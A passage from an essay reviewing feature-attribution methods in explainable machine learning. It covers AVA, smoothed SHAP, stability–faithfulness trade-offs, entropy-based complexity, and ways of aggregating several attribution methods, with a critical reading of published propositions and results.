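AVA lowers average sensitivity by between a third and a little over a half. The spreads are wide, and on Iris maximum sensitivity hardly changes. AVA might still have been more stable on nearly every individual case, but the paper doesn't report case-by-case differences. On MIMIC-III, the medical dataset that motivated the method, AVA increases complexity.

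SHAP's scores here are also hard to reconcile with the earlier table. On Adult, its maximum sensitivity was 0.060 within a radius of 2, but here it is 0.68 within a radius of 1. For any given case, a smaller neighbourhood can't have a larger maximum, so the two experiments probably scaled the attributions differently.

More seriously, the paper does not report AVA's faithfulness. Averaging over enough training cases will reduce sensitivity, so the lower scores don't show whether AVA's attributions still describe the model's behaviour on the case being explained.

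The 2019 experiments do attempt to measure accuracy. For each of five datasets, Bhatt and colleagues trained a small decision tree and treated the features it used as a "gold" set. They then trained four other models (two neural networks, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier) and measured the percentage of gold features that each attribution method recovered, with and without AVA. With AVA, this percentage rose in 36 of the 40 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest rises were about thirty points, on data about Titanic passengers. The three falls, including one from 95% to 85% on Iris, are exceptions that Bhatt and colleagues overlook when they write that AVA "consistently outperforms or matches" the original methods.

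However, the gold features are the ones the tree used, and the other models may have relied on different ones. On Iris, Integrated Gradients recovered only 18% of the gold features for one of the networks, while random choice would have recovered 50%. Either the attributions were very poor or the network used features that the tree did not. The test also favours averaging, because the tree gives one list of features for the whole dataset. Averaging over training cases moves an attribution towards the dataset's general pattern, which may improve recall even when the individual case is an exception.

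Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give an example of such an exception. Their model predicts a 9% chance that a 42-year-old in the Adult data has a high income, although the person does have one. SHAP gives age a positive attribution and education a negative one. With a moderately wide neighbourhood, Smoothed SHAP reverses both signs. Someone who saw only the smoothed version would be wrong about which way each feature moved this prediction.

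Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also tested smoothing on images of the digit 8, by deleting the pixels that the attributions marked as evidence against an 8. The model's relative confidence in 3 and 8 changed less when these pixels came from the smoothed attributions than when they came from the original attributions. The researchers expected this, since smoothing discards information about the individual image.

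They still see uses for smoothing. A person's weight varies during the day and scales are imprecise, so the average attribution over plausible weights may be more useful than the attribution for one reading. The smoothing should then vary weight but not fixed features such as age. They also suggest comparing the original and smoothed attributions to find unstable cases, which seems a better use of AVA than replacing SHAP with it.

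### The price of stability

A trade-off between stability and faithfulness arises whenever the model behaves differently at neighbouring inputs. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's stability depends on the model's, so explanations of a stable model can be stable without losing faithfulness. For other models, averaging over nearby inputs makes explanations more stable but can make them less faithful. They prove this for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at randomly perturbed copies of the input, and support the result with experiments on six methods.

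In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) let the user choose how to weight faithfulness to the model's gradients against stability across inputs. Their method finds the attributions that minimise a weighted sum of two penalties, one for departing from the gradients and one for differing between inputs. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the gradient is (1, 0) at an input where $x_1$ is larger and (0, 1) at one where $x_2$ is larger. Equal weights on the penalties yield attributions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and a larger weight on stability moves both towards (0.5, 0.5). Only a linear model avoids this compromise, because its gradient is the same everywhere.

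Making attributions less faithful does not always make them more stable. Tadesse and colleagues found that for a sum of cubes, adding more noise in SmoothGrad made the attributions less faithful and no more stable. The gradient of $x^3$ is $3x^2$, and averaging it over noise with variance $\delta^2$ gives $3x^2+3\delta^2$. The noise shifts every attribution by the same amount, so the differences between the attributions for different inputs stay the same.

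Other results are more encouraging. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that a median-based procedure made attributions much more stable while preserving their faithfulness. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues combined several methods using weights chosen for either stability or faithfulness. They describe AVA but do not include it in their comparison. In one test on an image classifier, the faithfulness correlation was 0.46 with weights chosen for stability, 0.47 with weights chosen for faithfulness and 0.43 with a plain average. With a different set of methods on the same classifier, the scores were 0.415, 0.481 and 0.444, so the weights chosen for stability gave lower faithfulness than a plain average.

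These findings are compatible if instability comes from both random error in the attribution method and changes that come from the model. Reducing the random error can improve both stability and faithfulness, as more samples probably would for Shapley Sampling, but removing the changes that come from the model makes the attribution less accurate. Bhatt's sensitivity measures do not distinguish the two sources.

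They also hold the model fixed, so they don't capture instability from retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete when features are strongly correlated. If income and debt ratio carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another may produce one that relies more on debt ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model would then change with retraining. The only way to avoid this is to rank the two features as tied, which leaves the ranking incomplete. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over neighbouring applicants would not help, because all their attributions come from the same model.

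The value of stability depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people auditing a model for compliance did better with more faithful explanations, while people reasoning about what would happen if an input changed did better with more stable ones. An auditor checking one refused loan therefore has good reason to prefer the applicant's own SHAP attribution to an AVA average, even if the SHAP attribution is less stable.

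## Complexity, and combining several methods into one explanation

An attribution can be accurate and stable but still hard to use. A doctor who gets seventeen numbers of similar size for one patient learns little about which sign to look at first. Bhatt and colleagues therefore want attributions to have low complexity, with most of the weight on a few features.

To measure this, they divide the absolute value of each feature's attribution by the sum of all the absolute values. The resulting shares add up to one, and complexity is their entropy:

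$$\mu_C=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}$$

Shares of (0.5, 0.5) give a complexity of 0.693, and shares of (0.9, 0.1) give 0.325. The minimum is 0, when one feature has all the weight, and the maximum for $d$ features is $\ln d$. Raising $e$ to the power of the complexity gives the number of equally weighted features that would have the same complexity, which is 2 for the first pair and about 1.4 for the second.

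Entropy measures how evenly the attribution is spread across features, not how many features receive some. If one feature has a share of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, the complexity is 0.56, so this explanation counts as simpler than one with two equal shares, whose complexity is 0.693. Entropy also doesn't depend on which features receive the attribution. For the model $f=3x_1+2x_2+x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), the correct attribution (3, 2, 1) has a complexity of 1.01, while (0, 0, 6), which credits everything to the least important feature, has a complexity of 0, the lowest possible. Plain gradients depend on units, so if two features have equal gradients, recording one of them in thousands of pounds instead of pounds lowers the complexity from 0.693 to 0.008.

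The published complexity scores for Iris do not seem to fit the definition. Iris has four features, so complexity cannot exceed $\ln 4=1.386$. The table comparing SHAP with AVA gives SHAP's complexity as 1.36 ± 0.36, but scores with that average and maximum can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.2. Base-2 logarithms would raise the maximum to 2 and could explain the figure.

The argument for low complexity is that people cannot take in much information at once. Decker and colleagues write that complexity measures rest on the premise that sparse attributions help readers. Neither they nor Bhatt and colleagues tested this premise on readers, so their results don't show whether a doctor would make better decisions with an explanation of complexity 0.325 than with one of 0.693.

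One of Decker's experiments suggests that how concentrated an explanation should be varies from case to case. The researchers combined six versions of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around the input. The versions differed in how strongly they favoured sparse attributions, and the researchers weighted them to make the combined explanation faithful and stable. The sparsest versions received significantly more weight when the object filled less than a fifth of the picture than when it filled more than three fifths.

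### Averages, medians and votes

The most general way to combine methods in the 2020 paper is a convex combination, a weighted average $w\phi^1+(1-w)\phi^2$ with $w$ between 0 and 1. It extends to any number of methods, and equal weights give the mean.

Bhatt and colleagues also derive the mean as the attribution closest to all the methods' attributions. Taking the mean of each feature's scores minimizes the sum of squared straight-line distances to those attributions (Proposition 2), while taking the median of each feature's scores minimizes the sum of absolute differences (Proposition 3). Both are standard results in statistics.

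Suppose three methods return (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0, 0.1, 0.9). The mean is about (0.37, 0.27, 0.37), so the third method's result makes $x_3$ as important as $x_1$. The median is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), which stays close to the first two results. But the median adds up to 0.9, while each original list adds up to 1, so a user who needs attributions that account for the whole change in output would have to rescale it. The mean preserves the total here, but it generally wouldn't if every attribution were first rescaled to length one, as in the paper.

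The third option uses only the order of the features. The Kemeny-Young rule, a voting procedure, treats each method as a voter and selects the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs of features. In the example, two methods rank the features $x_1,x_2,x_3$ and one ranks them in reverse, so the majority's order wins. Voting avoids the problem of different scales but discards the size of every contribution. It can also have more than one winner. If three methods return the orders $x_1,x_2,x_3$ and $x_2,x_3,x_1$ and $x_3,x_1,x_2$, all three tie. Checking every ranking quickly becomes impractical, since seventeen features have about 356 trillion possible orders. The 2020 experiments do not include the median or the vote.

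### Bounds on the combined attribution

Proposition 1 concerns average sensitivity:

$$\mu_A\bigl(w\phi^1+(1-w)\phi^2\bigr)\;\le\;w\,\mu_A(\phi^1)+(1-w)\,\mu_A(\phi^2)$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. When two attributions change, their average changes by no more than the average size of the two changes. The proof weights all neighbours equally, but the same argument works for any weighting.

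Bhatt and colleagues conclude from this that the combination is at most as sensitive as any of the methods alone, but that doesn't follow. If one method's attribution changes by 1 between an input and its only neighbour, and another's changes by 0.1 in the same direction, their mean changes by 0.55. The average is then more than five times as sensitive as the second method alone.

They also claim that sensitivity is lowest when all the weight is on one method. That is true of the upper bound in Proposition 1, which is a straight line in $w$ and so is lowest at one end, but the sensitivity itself can be lowest in between. For example, if one method's score for a feature rises by 1 between two inputs and another's falls by 1, equal weights cancel the changes and give a sensitivity of 0, while either method alone has a sensitivity of 1. Their final conclusion about optimised weights is still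 right. The search includes using only one method, so the best weights do at least as well as the best single method on the data used to choose them.

*MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses a convex combination of attribution methods in a measure of fairness. It cites the 2020 paper as having shown that combining explanations can reduce vulnerability to adversaries, but the 2020 experiments did not include any attacks.

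Proposition 4 makes a similar claim about accuracy. If $\phi^*$ is the optimal attribution and $\bar\phi$ is the mean of $m$ methods, then

$$\|\phi^*-\bar\phi\|\;\le\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|\phi^*-\phi^i\|$$

Bhatt and colleagues infer that "by aggregating, we do better than when using one explanation function alone", but the mean can be less accurate than the best method. If three methods have errors of 0.1, 1 and 1 in the same direction, the mean has an error of 0.7. The proposition is still useful to someone who cannot tell which method is best and would otherwise pick one at random, because the mean's error is no larger than the expected error of that choice. It can be much smaller if the methods err in different directions. But methods that share a baseline or an approximation may err in the same direction, and including both SHAP and Shapley Sampling counts the Shapley value twice.

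The proposition also makes a more basic assumption, that there is a single optimal attribution. In the earlier example of $\max(x_1,x_2)+0.2x_3$ at (1, 0.9, 1), the Shapley values (0.55, 0.45, 0.2) and the Integrated Gradients attribution (1, 0, 0.2) are both correct by their own definitions. Their mean, (0.775, 0.225, 0.2), is neither the average effect of adding each feature nor the accumulated gradient along the path. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only when the methods share choices such as the baseline and the path, and that it would be strange for plain gradients and SHAP to agree. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. This seems a better first step than averaging, which is easiest to justify when the methods are noisy estimates of the same quantity.

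### Lowering complexity

Averaging attributions can increase their complexity. In an example from the 2020 paper, the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a complexity of 0, but their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest complexity possible for two features. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose two algorithms that combine attributions without exceeding the complexity of the simplest one.

The first procedure, called gradient-descent style, starts from each method's attribution and moves towards the mean one feature at a time, but only when the move lowers complexity. It also moves from the mean towards each method's attribution in the same way. The result is the least complex endpoint. As printed, the update adds the derivative of complexity, which would raise complexity, so a minus sign is presumably missing.

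For the attributions (0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0.6), the mean is (0.9, 0.4). Starting from the first attribution, the algorithm raises $x_1$ to 0.9 because that increases its share, but leaves $x_2$ at 0.2. The result, (0.9, 0.2), has a complexity of 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the simpler of the two original attributions. No weighted average of the two equals (0.9, 0.2), so Propositions 1 and 4 do not apply to it. The order of the moves can matter, and Bhatt and his coauthors acknowledge that a poor choice can leave the algorithm stuck.

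The second algorithm, region shrinking, takes every pair of attributions, finds the point of lowest complexity on the line between them, keeps the simplest of these points and repeats. Every result is a weighted average of the original attributions.

This algorithm can improve on the simplest original only if the methods disagree about a feature's sign. When the signs agree, the shares of any weighted average lie between the shares of the originals. Mixing shares never gives a lower entropy than the lower of the two, so the simplest point is one of the originals and the algorithm returns it. When the signs differ, a feature's score and share are both zero at some point on the line between the attributions. For example, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.4) each have a complexity of 0.67, but their midpoint, (0.6, 0), has a complexity of 0. A reader would conclude that the second feature had no effect,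 although both methods give it 40% of the weight and disagree only about its direction.

The paper tests the two algorithms on one MNIST image, a handwritten 4. The last column gives the number of equally weighted pixels, out of 784, that would produce each score.

| Attribution | Complexity | Equivalent pixels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, the simplest single method | 3.688 | 40 |
| Convex combination | 3.685 | 40 |
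| Gradient-descent style | 3.575 | 36 |
| Region shrinking | 3.208 | 25 |

Region shrinking reduces complexity the most, and this reduction must depend on pixels where the methods disagreed about the sign. Bhatt and colleagues do not report how faithful the simplified attributions are, and they note that tabular data might suit these algorithms better. A more informative display would keep the (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.4) attributions separate and mark the second feature as disputed.

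### Choosing the weights for each prediction

Decker and colleagues developed the convex combination much further. They consider scores that measure an expected squared distance, $Q(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\|A\phi-b\|^2$, where lower is better. Infidelity has this form if $A$ is the perturbation and $b$ is the resulting change in the model's output. For a combination $\phi^w=\sum_i w_i\phi^i$, they prove an exact identity where Bhatt had an inequality:

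$$Q(\phi^w)=\sum_i w_iQ(\phi^i)-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i w_i\bigl\|A(\phi^i-\phi^w)\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

The combination's score is the weighted average of the methods' scores minus a term for their diversity. In the earlier example, the errors of 0.1, 1 and 1 have an average square of 0.67 and a diversity of 0.18, so averaging the methods gives a squared error of 0.49. Diversity lowers the error, but the best method alone has a squared error of 0.01.

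The identity needs a correction for squared average sensitivity, because $b$ is then each method's own attribution at a nearby input. The relevant diversity is how differently the methods' attributions change between inputs. For example, a method that always returns (1, 0) and one that always returns (0, 1) give very different attributions, but both have zero sensitivity, so averaging them cannot reduce it. The experiments do compare the changes, so this error does not affect their results.

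Finding the best weights is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve to its global minimum. Decker and colleagues solve it separately for each prediction, using 50 random perturbations, and score the result on 200 new ones. They prove that the expected loss from choosing weights on a limited sample shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

They tested this on 500 ImageNet photographs with seven attribution methods for each criterion. In the table, each row's optimised weights target that row's criterion, with infidelity as the target for faithfulness.

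| Criterion and network | Best single method | Plain mean | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity, VGG16 (lower is better) | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| Average sensitivity, MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| Average sensitivity, MLP-Mixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 |
| Faithfulness correlation, DenseNet121 (higher is better) | 0.388 | 0.370 | 0.406 |
| Faithfulness correlation, DeiT | 0.311 | 0.237 | 0.372 |

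The plain mean was more sensitive than the best single method on four of the five networks tested for sensitivity, and had a lower faithfulness correlation on all five tested for faithfulness. These results are counterexamples to the broad conclusions that Bhatt and colleagues drew from Propositions 1 and 4. Optimised weights beat the best single method on every network. The faithfulness gains also held when the researchers replaced pixels with zeros or the image's mean instead of the blurred values they had used when choosing the weights.

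Improving one criterion could still worsen another. On VGG16, weights chosen for faithfulness raised average sensitivity to 0.644, higher than that of the plain mean. Weights chosen for both criteria lowered it to 0.456. On DenseNet121, however, they gave a faithfulness correlation of 0.380, slightly below that of the best single method.

The method also has drawbacks. Decker and colleagues take absolute values before combining explanations, so the result does not distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. A method's weight often varies from almost 0 to almost 1 between images, so two explanations from the same system may measure different mixtures of quantities. Choosing the weights for stability took about 23 seconds per image on VGG16, compared with less than a second for faithfulness. The quality of the weights is also limited by the quality of the measure they optimise.

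The researchers suggest that the same framework could lower complexity, though they did not test this. It would use a sum of squared attributions in which values are capped at a threshold. Because the weights determine which values are capped, the problem is no longer a quadratic program.

### Votes, regions and ensembles

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, return to voting but give better methods more influence. They score LIME, SHAP and the rule-based method Anchor for complexity, faithfulness and stability. Each method's weight depends on how close its scores are to the best on all three criteria and how far they are from the worst. From each method, a feature receives the method's weight divided by the square of the feature's rank, so a feature ranked second receives a quarter as much as one ranked first.

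The researchers aimed only to keep the combined ranking from coming last on any criterion. They tested it on random forests for five datasets, with five or ten cases in each comparison. In the main tests, the combination came first or second on complexity, but SHAP was always the most stable. On PAKDD2010, a credit dataset, the combination was last or tied for last on faithfulness, depending on how they calculated the weights. When they replaced the weighted sum with a Condorcet vote, which compares features in pairs, the combination came last on complexity in all five datasets.

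The complexity results are hard to interpret because the formula uses only the features' ranks. If two rankings cover the same number of features and neither has ties, they contain the same ranks and get the same score, so any difference in score comes from ties. A ranking could appear simpler because it fails to separate the less important features.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, average attributions from a nearest-neighbours model, a random forest and a neural network. They measure robustness by how little the ranking of features changes when the input changes slightly. On all five of their datasets, the average was more robust than the worst of the three models and less robust than the best. On bank-marketing data it scored 65.75%, compared with 78.74% for the neural network alone. They also point out that scores of $(v,v,-2v)$ for one feature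 average to zero, which hides a strong disagreement, as region shrinking does.

*GRANITE* (2026), by contrast, looks for the source of the disagreement. It repeatedly splits the data into regions where interactions between features, or dependence among them, have less effect on the attributions. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ when $x_2$ is positive and $-x_1$ otherwise. Methods may divide the credit for this interaction differently, but after a split at $x_2=0$ the model depends only on $x_1$ on each side. Explanations that compare a case only with others on its own side can then agree, and the split shows how $x_2$ affects the output.

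When the disagreement comes from training several models, *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging the models' predictions and explaining the resulting ensemble. The paper studies feature importance across a whole population, mainly with two measures based on prediction error. LOCO is the increase in error when a model lacks a feature, and SAGE divides the reduction in error among the features by Shapley's rule.

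The order of averaging matters because error is not linear. If the right answer is 0 and two models predict 1 and −1, each has a squared error of 1, but their average prediction has none. Averaging the predictions first can therefore remove errors that remain when the models' importance scores are averaged instead. On three artificial benchmarks with known importances, explaining the ensemble gave more accurate LOCO and SAGE scores. In breast cancer data, it also placed known driver genes nearer the top of the ranking. Paillard and colleagues then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for its members, and showed more clearly the importance of two proteins with known links to insulin and fat.

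The advantage was small for two other measures, which compare the same model's error before and after changing a feature. Integrated Gradients gets no advantage, because the attribution of an average model is exactly the average of the models' attributions. The same is true of plain gradients and of exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline. The recommendation suits a biologist who wants to know which proteins matter and can train as many models as she likes. It doesn't suit a lender explaining a past refusal, because the lender has to explain the model that made the decision, and an ensemble trained afterwards is a different model.
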